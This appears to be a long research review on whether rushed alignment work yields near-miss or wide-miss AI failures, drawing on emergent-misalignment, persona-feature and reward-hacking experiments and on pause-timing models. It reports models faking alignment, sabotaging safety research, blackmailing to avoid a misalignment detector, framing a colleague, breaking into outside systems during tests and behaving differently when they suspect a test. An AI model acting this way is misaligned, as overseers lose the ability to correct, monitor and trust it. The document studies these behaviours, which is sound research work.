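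Cutting the work that keeps an AI correctable, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider very important, may be the most dangerous choice. If a company deployed an AI early and the AI resisted correction, any flaws it had then could become permanent, whether its values were almost human or completely alien. Deadlines make developers more likely to cut this work because it is hard and its benefits may not appear until the AI is much more powerful.

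### Alignment work done by AI

A short schedule doesn't always mean less alignment work, because AI systems can do some of it. Curi and colleagues report that in September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern". In the two-threshold model, a project that does 20 units of alignment work a year for two years has a 50% chance of success. Cutting the schedule to one year lowers the chance to 24%. But if AI doubles the rate of useful work, the project still does 40 units in that year and its chance stays at 50%.

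AI speeds up alignment work less if people still have to do part of it themselves, such as checking results or deciding what the AI should value. If that part is a quarter of the work, making the rest ten times faster makes the whole project only about three times faster. AI also speeds up the work of making AI more powerful. If that work became four times faster, each new level of ability would arrive with about a quarter less alignment work done than if AI had helped with neither.

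Researchers have proposed using weaker but aligned models to monitor stronger ones. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, told Transformer that the basic methods for this kind of supervision had worked better than he expected, though people had put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. A company with a deadline might quickly get a lot of useful work from these methods.

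A hurried project would also rely on a fairly new approach to a problem of unknown difficulty, perhaps with no second chance if it failed. The more work people hand over to AI, the harder it is for them to tell whether the work is good. An assistant with slightly wrong values, or one that had learned to produce research that merely looks convincing, could pass its mistakes on to the next system.

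AI may also be much better at fixing obvious alignment faults than at fixing those of a system too clever for people to check. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". If AI mainly helps with faults that people can see, it could quickly bring hurried projects close to the right values but do little to take them further. They would then be likely to stop at a near miss, as we would expect from the argument about haste. Curi and colleagues report that Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to do so.

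## What the failures of present AI models resemble

Experiments on present language models show how an AI that has learned from human writing behaves when its training goes wrong. If the flawed model acts like a distorted human character, an alignment project that stops early could easily end in a near miss. A wide miss is more likely if the model acts like an indifferent optimizer, pursuing a score and ignoring everything else.

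### What models learn before alignment training

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a large collection of books, articles and web pages. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, using example conversations and reinforcement learning. After pretraining alone, the model can continue a love letter or a torturer's confession, and doing either well takes some grasp of what people care about and how they hurt each other. The model therefore has these concepts, including cruelty, before anyone tries to align it.

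OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes models that can act like different "personas", or types of people, some helpful and honest and others careless or misleading. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) summarizes a similar theory from Anthropic, in which pretraining gives a model a repertoire of characters and post-training mostly selects and refines one. An assistant that turned out badly would then be a character from that repertoire, such as a villain or a cynic, rather than something alien.

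Having a concept is different from having a goal, though. In the online material for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would adopt preferences just because its training text mentions them. They add that if it did, it would care about Hell roughly as much as Heaven, unless something biased it towards what people speak of fondly. For anyone worried about s-risks, such an AI would be much more frightening than an indifferent one.

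### Training on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a model to behave badly at one narrow task can make it behave badly at many others. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further, on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with security holes, without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). Betley's group called this emergent misalignment. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in one open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

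Models did not become malicious in two control experiments. In one, they were trained on secure code. In the other, they were trained on the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class, so the code alone can't explain the malice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes one possible explanation, that the model treats bad work as evidence about the kind of author who would produce it. Someone who secretly sabotages a customer's code is probably untrustworthy in other ways too.

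The second control was not as free of misalignment as it first looked. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational examples and then asked it ordinary questions. It gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the questions were placed inside a classroom request like those in the training examples, and almost never when they were asked on their own.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on bad advice has the same effect as training it on bad code. They trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. The model trained on wrong answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when a user asked for ways to make money quickly. Training on correct advice did not have this effect. Reinforcement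 learning could also produce the effect, even though it gives a model only a score for each answer and no bad example to copy. Wang and colleagues think this is because the model already contains something like a general idea of being bad, so training needs very little information to pick it out.

The 2019 bug at OpenAI reversed a whole objective, whereas in these experiments a narrow bad habit was enough to change much of a model's character.

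### The villain inside the model

Wang and colleagues then looked for what had changed inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many features that each tend to respond to a recognizable kind of text. Of the 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after the bad training. They artificially strengthened each one to see what the model would do, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment best.

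The most powerful of these features, called the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made ordinary GPT-4o talk like a comically evil character, and weakening it suppressed the misalignment in the badly trained models. Several other features related to sarcasm, including sarcastic advice and sarcastic dialogue in fan fiction.

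Later work suggests that the misaligned persona exists before fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that a single pattern of activity, already present in models before any fine-tuning, is behind misalignment in four unrelated fields. Blocking this pattern during the bad training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had received no bad training raised misalignment to as much as 45.4%. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes a feature with the opposite effect, an "assistant persona" feature that becomes weaker in misaligned models. Strengthening it brings their misalignment below 1%.

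In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the kind of text that activates such features. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning a model on these documents did not reliably make it misaligned, but fine-tuning it on the same content rewritten as questions and answers did. Apparently the model has to be trained to answer as the villain.

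A model taught one bad habit can become bad in general. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites an argument by Soligo and colleagues that models learn this general change more easily than the narrow one. If that is right, small errors in training will often have large effects on a model's character.

This is the best support from present models for the stopping premise. A small amount of bad training can turn a model from a helpful assistant into a villain, because it can already play either part. A project that got its model to behave well with little effort, and then made a mistake late in training, could end up with a hostile model instead of an indifferent one.

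### Cheating on tests

Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly. For example, a model asked to write a program might make the program exit before any of the tests can run. On its own, this looks like the behavior of an indifferent optimizer, since the model pursues only the score.

In a 2025 Anthropic study, MacDiarmid and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on programming tasks that allowed cheating. Models that learned to cheat also pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious people, as Jose and Stastny (2026) report in *Shallow Beliefs*.

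Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3 70B, a model anyone can download. They gave it 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, along with hints about how to cheat. A control group trained on a version with the loopholes closed. Only the models that learned to cheat became clearly more misaligned. In one misalignment test, a model could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that detects misaligned AI. In another, a model working as a trading assistant could frame a human colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the firm to expand its AI trading.

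In both scenarios, hurting a person is only a means for the model to get something else. People who worry about wide misses expect an indifferent AI to behave this way, whereas a sadistic one would hurt people without needing a reason.

However, another part of the experiment fits the persona theory better. Jose and Stastny told some models during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. These models still cheated, but they scored about as low on misalignment as models that never cheated. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same. As with the insecure code, the meaning of the act seems to matter more than the act itself, which would be strange if the model were simply an optimizer with no character to corrupt. But Jose and Stastny mention a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from telling models that cheating was acceptable, at least on the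 models they tested.

Training a model to cheat doesn't always make it malicious. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real programming tasks, and it scored 0% on their main test of malice, but it did become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Incidents outside these experiments look more like indifference. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave a model a hacking test that a setup mistake had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. It did no damage. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their task. Nothing in either account suggests that the models wanted anyone to suffer.

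### What more alignment training changes

The most useful experiments for the argument about haste vary the amount or timing of a model's alignment training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained fairly small models from scratch on different mixtures of text. They then gave each model thousands of dangerous situations and asked which of two options, one aligned and one misaligned, an AI assistant would choose. The questions came in two sets, and the added documents covered the situations in only one of them. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned option before any post-training.

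| Pretraining text | Situations covered | Other situations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents about aligned AIs made up only about 1% of the training text, and adding them late worked nearly as well as adding them throughout pretraining. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout chose the misaligned option 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model trained on a tenth as many, all at the end of pretraining. Even a developer in a great hurry could add documents this late. The result fits the idea that quick and obvious techniques bring an AI fairly close to human values, although choosing between two written options is much easier than acting well.

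Low-effort alignment can also be easy to undo. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to assign ships to trade routes. They first trained one model on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) about an egalitarian charter for ship dispatchers, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour profit over the charter, that figure fell to 13%.

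The second model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the first, so a company that only asked about its values wouldn't have noticed the difference. The model just made money, rather than turning against the charter and looking for unfair assignments. This is a clue that failure may look more like a wide miss than like SignFlip.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) found that when 1% of a model's training examples involved cheating, the model learned to cheat, and later reinforcement learning spread the cheating to other kinds of task. Such slight contamination could easily happen by accident, and a company in a hurry has less time to find it.

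A careful attempt to give a model a good character doesn't prevent the problem. Khursheed and colleagues trained a model to follow a short constitution that included honesty and avoiding harm, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as maths problems. Halfway through the second stage, the model gave seriously harmful answers to 60% of such requests, compared with 82% for a model without the character training. By the end, the two rates were about equal. When the model with the character training gave harmful answers, it nearly always reasoned that its rules didn't apply, for instance because a shiv (an improvised knife) is "just a small weapon". The other model did this for only about a third of its harmful answers. People often make similar excuses when they break their own rules, and the model's excuses suggest that it kept some of its good character, though this did little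 to prevent harmful answers.

The near-miss argument also seems to imply that better-aligned models should fail worse, because they have more detailed values to reverse. So far there is little evidence of this. Wang and colleagues repeated their bad-advice experiments on a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. In their reinforcement learning experiments, the models without safety training became substantially more misaligned than those with it. Tice and colleagues found that training a model on text about aligned AIs did not protect it from emergent misalignment, but they don't report that it made the misalignment worse.

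One partial exception is an experiment by Jose and Stastny, who tried to protect a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a helpful way of finding faults. The model's answers seemed to reflect that view, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that hadn't been trained on the documents. Well-meant alignment work made this failure worse, but by strengthening a link between cheating and bad character, not by giving the model a fuller picture of human values.

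The overall results also don't show a hump like the near-miss curve. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in different proportions, then asked questions using a prompt that resembled the coding examples. GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rose from 22.3% when a fifth of the mixture was insecure code to 25% when nine-tenths was. On some individual questions, misalignment peaked at an intermediate mixture and then fell, and the differences were too large to be noise. But the share of bad data in a training set is a poor stand-in for alignment effort.

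### Malicious answers and lasting goals

Recommending a bank robbery is very different from having a stable goal of making people suffer. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control people, or promotes something illegal or unethical, so a single sentence can be enough. To be like SignFlip, an AI would have to keep the same goal for years, make plans to achieve it and stop anyone from correcting it.

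The malicious personas don't seem nearly that consistent. Weckauff and colleagues trained six versions of one model, each on a different kind of bad data, and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned AI or a misaligned one. The versions trained on bad financial, medical or sports advice picked the misaligned AI at least 96% of the time. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice always picked the aligned one. Yet when these three versions answered a set of questions ten times each, they gave at least one harmful answer to between 65% and 97% of the questions.

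*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that the bad training may also damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart. If so, some of what looks like malice would be confusion. The near-miss argument would not cover that confusion, because it would be a malfunction rather than a wrong goal.

The malice is also easy to remove, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues trained their malicious coding model on 120 examples of secure code, and its misalignment almost disappeared. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that researchers have found several quick ways to realign such models.

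But some misalignment can remain hidden, as it did in two models from Dubiński and colleagues that would have passed standard tests. They trained a misaligned GPT-4o on 10,000 examples of good conversation, after which its answers to ordinary questions seemed fine. When a prompt resembled the original coding examples, it still gave a misaligned answer about once in 250 tries. They trained the other model on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. It responded normally to a user who was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to one who was bored on a fishing trip.

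If training on 120 examples can correct an AI's behaviour, the AI doesn't have the kind of goal that the severity premise is about. These experiments show that training that almost succeeded can produce hostile behaviour, which is one of the claims the argument depends on, but not that the hostility would last in an AI able to resist retraining, or that it would develop into a plan.

### Models that suspect a test

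Models that suspect they are being tested make all this evidence harder to interpret, a problem the UK AI Security Institute raised in December 2026. An AI with cruel goals would have as much reason to hide them as one with alien goals, so test awareness doesn't favour either view of how models fail. But it weakens the claim that cheap training brings models close to human values.

Baines and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues on a version of Claude Opus trained to seek reward. It took destructive actions to get the reward, but in chat tests it seemed the same as the normal model used for comparison.

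Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. Khursheed and colleagues mention an incident in which a Claude model kept attacking real targets, arguing that they were simulated. The attacks were harmful, but the model might not have continued them if it had believed real people were involved.

Earlier in 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* used 25 expert interviews to examine how audits, monitoring and investigations might become less reliable as AI improves. A company short of time would depend on quick audits, which are the easiest kind to pass for a model that can tell it is being tested.

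### Byrnes's case for ruthless superintelligence

Even perfectly reliable tests of present models might be a poor guide to much more capable ones. Byrnes argues this in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, a 2026 dialogue with an imaginary optimist. He expects that, unless someone invents new alignment techniques, artificial superintelligence (ASI) will lie, cheat and steal whenever that benefits it, and won't care whether anyone lives or dies.

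Byrnes starts from the fact that an AI can't found a successful company or invent a new science by acting at random. He thinks that in practice only two things could explain how it finds the right actions. It might imitate people who have the relevant skills, or it might have desires about the future and search for actions that will fulfil them, which he calls consequentialism.

He says language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, and that they aren't ruthless because the people they imitate mostly aren't. But he thinks imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know. He therefore expects superintelligence to come either from a different kind of AI or from language models that someone has changed to rely on consequentialism. He expects both to be ruthless by default, because programs that search for the best way to reach an objective will use any means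 available. Such a program turns "it's good if the human is happy" into a drive to make the human's happiness as certain as possible, perhaps by forcibly drugging them, and turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

If Byrnes is right, the human-like character of present models won't survive, and the experiments on personas have little to do with the AI that matters most. That would count against the stopping premise. But how ruthlessly an AI pursues its goal doesn't settle how close the goal is to human values. Byrnes's own example is an AI that drugs people to keep them happy, and its goal, unlike a paperclip maximizer's, is recognizably about human happiness. An AI that built huge numbers of minds in pursuit of a slightly wrong idea of happiness would be Tomasik's MisconfiguredMinds.

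The first commenter points out that reinforcement learning is already a growing part of how companies train language models. These models start by imitating people, so they might get better at pursuing goals while keeping human-like ones. People invent things by caring about results, and social instincts keep most of them from being ruthless. The commenter asks why an AI couldn't learn both traits from people.

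Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world and have to create new sciences and technologies, as humanity did. If they kept whatever new ideas seemed right, Byrnes thinks, their errors would pile up until the whole system went wrong, so they would have to select ideas by their results. Over the centuries, this selection would dilute the influence of pretraining until hardly anything human was left.

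The commenter, who was partly playing devil's advocate, thinks people could probably build such a system from language models and reinforcement learning, but would probably make it ruthless by accident unless they were extremely lucky or really knew what they were doing. A company in a hurry is less likely to have that expertise.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay written in reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, is more hopeful. It points out that models trained to follow instructions in one narrow area, such as answering questions in English, also follow them in other languages and in programming. It argues that this happens because a pretrained model already has the concept of following instructions, so a little training is enough to bring it out. The habit might carry over to situations where an AI has far more power. It might only need to carry over in small steps,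 since an AI that people could trust with a year-long research task might build one that they could trust with a two-year task, and so on.

One reader objects that Claude still cheats on programming tasks that take an hour. People can check whether it has tampered with the tests, but it would be much harder to check whether its alignment research was honest. Another problem is that bad behaviour may spread as easily as good behaviour. The essay argues that good behaviour spreads easily because the model already has the concept, and Wang and colleagues give almost the same explanation for emergent misalignment, in which bad behaviour spreads. A small amount of training could therefore make an AI behave much better or much worse.

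How much an AI's goals resemble human ones depends largely on when people lose the ability to correct it. Byrnes's sealed world runs for thousands of years, but an AI might take control long before pretraining had lost its influence. Its goals could then still be close to human ones, with whatever distortions its last stage of training had added. If it had first gone through enormous amounts of reinforcement learning, it would be more likely to resemble the indifferent AI that critics of the argument expect.

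## What the argument implies for speeding up or slowing down

Slowing down AI development can allow more time for alignment work. But if near misses are worse than wide misses, more work isn't always better for someone whose main concern is suffering. A project that starts far from success might go from a wide miss to a near miss in the extra time. The case for slowing down therefore depends on how close to success projects would get with and without the delay.

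### Which side of the peak projects are on

Suppose a delay moves an amount of probability *b* from wide misses to near misses, and an amount *a* from near misses to success. This is haste in reverse, so the signs in the earlier formula change:

change in expected suffering = *b*(*N* − *W*) − *a*(*N* − *S*)

If even a rushed project would be past the peak of near-miss risk, delaying it for more alignment work makes near misses less likely. The delay then reduces expected suffering no matter how bad near misses are, provided success involves less suffering than a wide miss. The same is true of any delay that doesn't make near misses more likely.

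If both projects are before the peak, the delay adds more near misses than it removes. For example, a modest delay might move ten percentage points of probability from wide misses to near misses, but only four from near misses to success. With the earlier weights of 1 for a wide miss and 0.2 for a success, the delay raises expected suffering if a near miss is more than about 1.5 times as bad as a wide miss.

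When the projects are on opposite sides of the peak, near-miss risk rises and then falls during the delay, so the result depends on the size of the rise and the fall. The table is based on the assumption that success involves the least suffering.

| Beliefs | Effect of a delay on expected suffering |
|---|---|
| Near misses are no worse than wide misses | Falls |
| Alignment can succeed without passing through near misses | Falls |
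| Near misses are worse, and both projects are past the peak | Falls |
| Near misses are much worse, and both projects are before the peak | Rises |
| Near misses are worse, and the projects are on opposite sides of the peak | Could rise or fall |

Some critics of the argument about haste expect hurried projects to fail crudely. If they are right, and near misses are much worse than wide misses, a modest delay could cause more suffering than haste would, and only a long delay would clearly help. Byrnes, by contrast, expects the obvious techniques to keep almost any project from missing widely. On his view *b* is close to zero, so even a short delay helps a little.

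### Pauses that end too soon

Delaying a project that is before the peak may help only if the delay is long enough to take it well past the peak. In the two-threshold model, with near misses three times as bad as wide misses, a pause that raises a project's effort from 5 to 80 lowers expected suffering from 1.44 to 0.85. If the pause ends early, at an effort of 20, expected suffering rises to 1.83. Starting the pause therefore lowers expected suffering only if the chance of finishing it is above 40%, or above 62% if near misses are five times as bad.

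For a project already past the peak, every bit of extra work helps, so even an abandoned pause is better than none.

A very long pause would also give human values time to change, and an AI aligned after the pause would serve whatever values people had by then. In his essay on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik considers such drift somewhat dangerous, though perhaps less so than drift in the values of a near-miss AI, because basic human instincts probably prevent the worst changes. He would fear, for example, a revival among the world's elites of the belief that most of humanity deserves eternal torture. But he thinks it plausible that human values will keep improving for at least the next few decades.

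### Fast to capability, then a brief pause

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works out how long to wait before launching superintelligence if we count only the interests of people alive today. Philosophers call this a person-affecting perspective. An impersonal perspective would also count everyone who might live in the future.

Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Some 170,000 people die every day, and a successful superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years, whereas the average person now has about 40 years left. Let *x* be the chance that an immediate launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if:

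(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. Waiting may be better still, because safety research reduces the risk. But in the model, about 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting. The table shows the best delay for various starting risks. "Progress" is the share of the remaining risk that safety work removes each year.

| Progress per year | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
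|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19%. Another year of research would then remove only about two percentage points of risk, which is not enough to make up for the ordinary deaths that would occur during that year. Long delays are unnecessary if progress is very fast. If it is very slow, they achieve too little to be worthwhile unless the risk is extremely high.

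Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady progress. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AI becomes capable enough to launch, because researchers can then study the actual system and use it in their work. In one scenario, they reduce the risk by 70% a year for the first few months, by 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", by which he means moving quickly towards capable AI and then being ready to pause briefly before deploying it fully.

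In this scenario, a pause of 1.3 years cuts a starting risk of 50% to about 26%. In the model, all the remaining risk is a risk of death. But if the quick early gains came mainly from replacing alien goals with nearly human ones, a brief pause could end when near-miss risk is close to its peak. The pause also adds alignment effort only while people can still correct the AI.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. Several would leave a project with less useful alignment work than its planners expected. Paperwork could crowd out safety research, or development could move to less scrupulous groups. Hardware and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI abilities jumped when it ended and left little time for alignment work at each new level.

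Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, because this needs no new enforcement system and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But leads are now a few months at most, so this kind of pause is the most likely to end partway through the work. A government moratorium could last longer, but might exempt the military or never end. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced, Bostrom thinks the two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors checking that the biggest computing centres were idle.

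### Outcomes worse than death

Bostrom's calculation allows for three outcomes: people go on living and dying as they do now, AI gives them very long lives, or AI kills them. Commenting on the paper, a user named cousin_it objects that AI could also do much worse than kill everyone, for instance by trapping large numbers of people in servitude. The commenter thinks many near misses would be this bad, and finds one kind increasingly likely, in which powerful people align an AI to themselves and use it to rule everyone else forever.

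Another commenter replies that servitude makes no economic sense once machines are better than people at everything. The critic answers that powerful people also want to feel dominant. Such servitude is a near miss only in a loose sense, since the AI does what its controllers want. But an AI with slightly wrong values could also keep people alive in terrible conditions, and Bostrom's model leaves that out too.

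One reader defends the omission as deliberate, since Bostrom limits the paper to "mundane" considerations and sets aside "arcane" ones, such as aliens, trade between superintelligences and digital minds with moral status. Someone else replies that fates worse than death "are hardly arcane", because they happen every day, and that the advanced medicine Bostrom imagines would also make it possible to inflict much worse ones. The defence is reasonable for digital minds, which Bostrom excludes, but weaker for living people kept in misery, since their interests are the subject of the paper.

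Including such fates lowers the acceptable risk and lengthens the best delay. Suppose every failed launch kept people alive for 1,400 years in lives as bad as those after a success would be good. The highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch would fall from 97% to about 49%. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best delay would grow from eight months to just over seven years. The results are the same if only a tenth of failures turn out this way, the rest kill everyone, and each year of misery cancels ten good years.

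*AI Doomers Should Raise Hell* makes a similar point without the arithmetic. Older leaders may favour a race because it improves their chances of living long enough to live forever, but the essay argues that racing looks much worse once they consider the risk of lasting pain.

These calculations assume that safety work makes every kind of failure rarer at the same rate. If early safety work instead made deaths less likely but near misses more likely, as the order premise implies, the risk of fates worse than death could be a reason either to launch sooner or never to launch.

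The paper's narrow focus on existing people also matters. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that most people would refuse these gambles and that many care about future generations. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence. One reader recalculated Bostrom's delays for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk and 10% progress, the delay grew from eight months to 11 years.

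Bostrom replied in the comments that the person-affecting view isn't his overall position. He thinks it may deserve some weight in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly where different ethical theories have seats. The paper says that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Whether to want less alignment work

Gloor, Tomasik and Tobias Baumann, another writer on s-risks, do not conclude that there should be less alignment work. Someone concerned only with suffering might conclude this if near misses are the worst outcomes and projects seem unlikely to align AI more closely than that.

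Cutting alignment work would produce more indifferent AIs, which might also cause vast suffering through their workers, simulations and wars. In a discussion under Baumann's *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* (2018), Gloor argues that the worst failures wouldn't arise if nobody had ever tried to align AI. Baumann is less sure, partly because a completely misaligned AI could come into conflict with aligned ones. He adds that even if some alignment work had made near misses possible, more work wouldn't necessarily make them more likely. People are already trying to align AI, so the choice now depends on the effect of adding to their efforts.

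In *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*, Gloor concludes that alignment work is probably good on suffering-focused views, though its results could vary widely depending on how researchers do it. He expects it to be roughly neutral or slightly good if they pay little attention to the worst outcomes, and very good if they try hard to avoid them. He is optimistic partly because people who want a wonderful future and people who want to prevent a terrible one both have reasons to keep AI correctable and to gain more time to think. But he warns that the two groups' priorities may diverge if researchers feel strong pressure from short timelines.

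Gloor is less hesitant about haste itself. He thinks careful, cooperative development, without arms races that lead to "ill-considered, rushed approaches", would be exceptionally good from every perspective. He holds this view partly because he hopes more cooperative developers would take precautions against the worst failures. The near-miss curve alone doesn't support it, since a little extra care could move a project towards the curve's peak.

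Moral uncertainty is another reason not to oppose alignment work. The argument depends on giving suffering much more weight than happiness, and few people can be certain that this weighting is right. Someone who gives some credence to several moral views should look for work that does well on most of them, and weaker alignment does badly on nearly all. Gloor also argues that people with different values should cooperate by giving more weight to projects that others find valuable and less to those that others find harmful. In return, people who want a flourishing future can help prevent s-risks. Sotala and Gloor describe preventing them as a common interest of many value systems.

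Cooperation matters even more because the possible benefit is so uncertain. Magnus Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause* (2024) cites Tomasik's estimate of a 52% chance that human-controlled AI would lead to less suffering than uncontrolled AI. Odds so close to even are a weak suffering-focused reason to promote human control, and an even weaker reason to undermine it when most people badly want it.

### Acting when the effects are unclear

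Vinding criticizes AI pause campaigners who treat human control as good and loss of control as bad, because either could lead to extreme suffering. He doesn't oppose campaigning for a pause, but he finds it highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would help, even on views that don't focus on suffering.

St Jules applies this kind of doubt to AI safety work in general. In the exchange with Byrnes that began with his post *Why does (any particular) AI safety work reduce s-risks* (2021), he describes his position as "complex cluelessness", meaning that there are strong considerations on both sides and no clearly right way to weigh them.

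Calculating expected value normally requires a single set of probabilities, but St Jules thinks reasonable people could choose very different ones and reach opposite conclusions about whether a project helps. A small, definite benefit doesn't settle the question, because larger, uncertain effects could outweigh it. He therefore looks for portfolios of projects in which some make up for the risks of others. For example, a group might pair general alignment research with work on preventing the worst failures.

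Byrnes finds this too pessimistic. He argues that safety research only has to be better than making everything up at the last minute. He imagines two equally skilled teams about to play a complicated new board game. One spends an hour studying the rules and planning, while the other throws the rulebook away and watches television. The first team has no feedback yet and might talk itself into a bad strategy, but Byrnes would still bet on it.

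The analogy leaves out the feature that worries St Jules. The worst a team can do is lose the game, whether it plans badly or not at all. But an AI project that does more alignment work might end up with a near miss that is worse than the failure it would otherwise have had.

St Jules agrees that thinking about what to do is mostly harmless if nobody publishes the results, but other researchers may use published results for purposes he considers dangerous. Byrnes suggests judging each publication separately. Some are good on at least one plausible view and harmless on all the others, so researchers can publish them. Others involve trade-offs, though authors can sometimes remove the risky parts. Byrnes thinks most technical safety work belongs in the harmless group. St Jules thinks much less of it does, and agrees that this is their main difference.

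Deep uncertainty about whether more alignment work would increase suffering doesn't support cutting back either, because the effect of doing less is equally uncertain.

### Work aimed at near misses

Tomasik advises promoting research on avoiding near misses instead of trying to change the total amount of alignment work. This avoids much of the uncertainty, because making near misses rarer or less severe helps on either side of the peak, provided it doesn't greatly reduce the chance of success. Changing the total is useful only to someone who knows which side projects are on.

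Baumann gives another reason to focus on this work. Companies have commercial reasons to make AI do what its users want, but little reason to pay for precautions against astronomical suffering. He therefore expects these precautions to remain much more neglected than ordinary alignment, so an extra researcher working on them could make a bigger difference.

Gloor suggests that developers could make AI systems correctable, which would give people longer to notice a flaw. They could also build an AI that does what a human overseer would approve of after thinking about the situation for a very long time. Like Yudkowsky, Gloor favours starting with a limited AI, which he hopes could make the world more stable and prevent arms races.

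These proposals are at an early stage, so someone who wants to reduce near-miss risk can't fund a known solution. In his comments on Baumann's essay, Gloor dismisses most of his ideas from 2016 as inapplicable and "clumsy" compared with the most promising alignment methods. He would now prefer more research on bargaining and threats between AIs.

What people do during a delay may matter as much as how long it lasts. Suppose a project that hasn't yet reached the peak in risk spends six months making its AI easier to correct. The AI's values may end up no closer to human ones, but any mistake in them is less likely to become permanent. Six months spent teaching the AI a more detailed picture of human values could instead increase the risk, if the project then deployed it without finishing the work.

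### Views that prize good futures

For people who give great weight to creating good futures, losing the chance of success matters far more than the difference between a near miss and a wide miss. Häggström quotes an extreme version of this view from a 2013 paper in which Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point has an expected value at least a hundred times that of a million human lives. On a view like this, a delay is worthwhile if it makes success even slightly more likely, and a modest delay can be good even if it also turns some wide misses into near misses.

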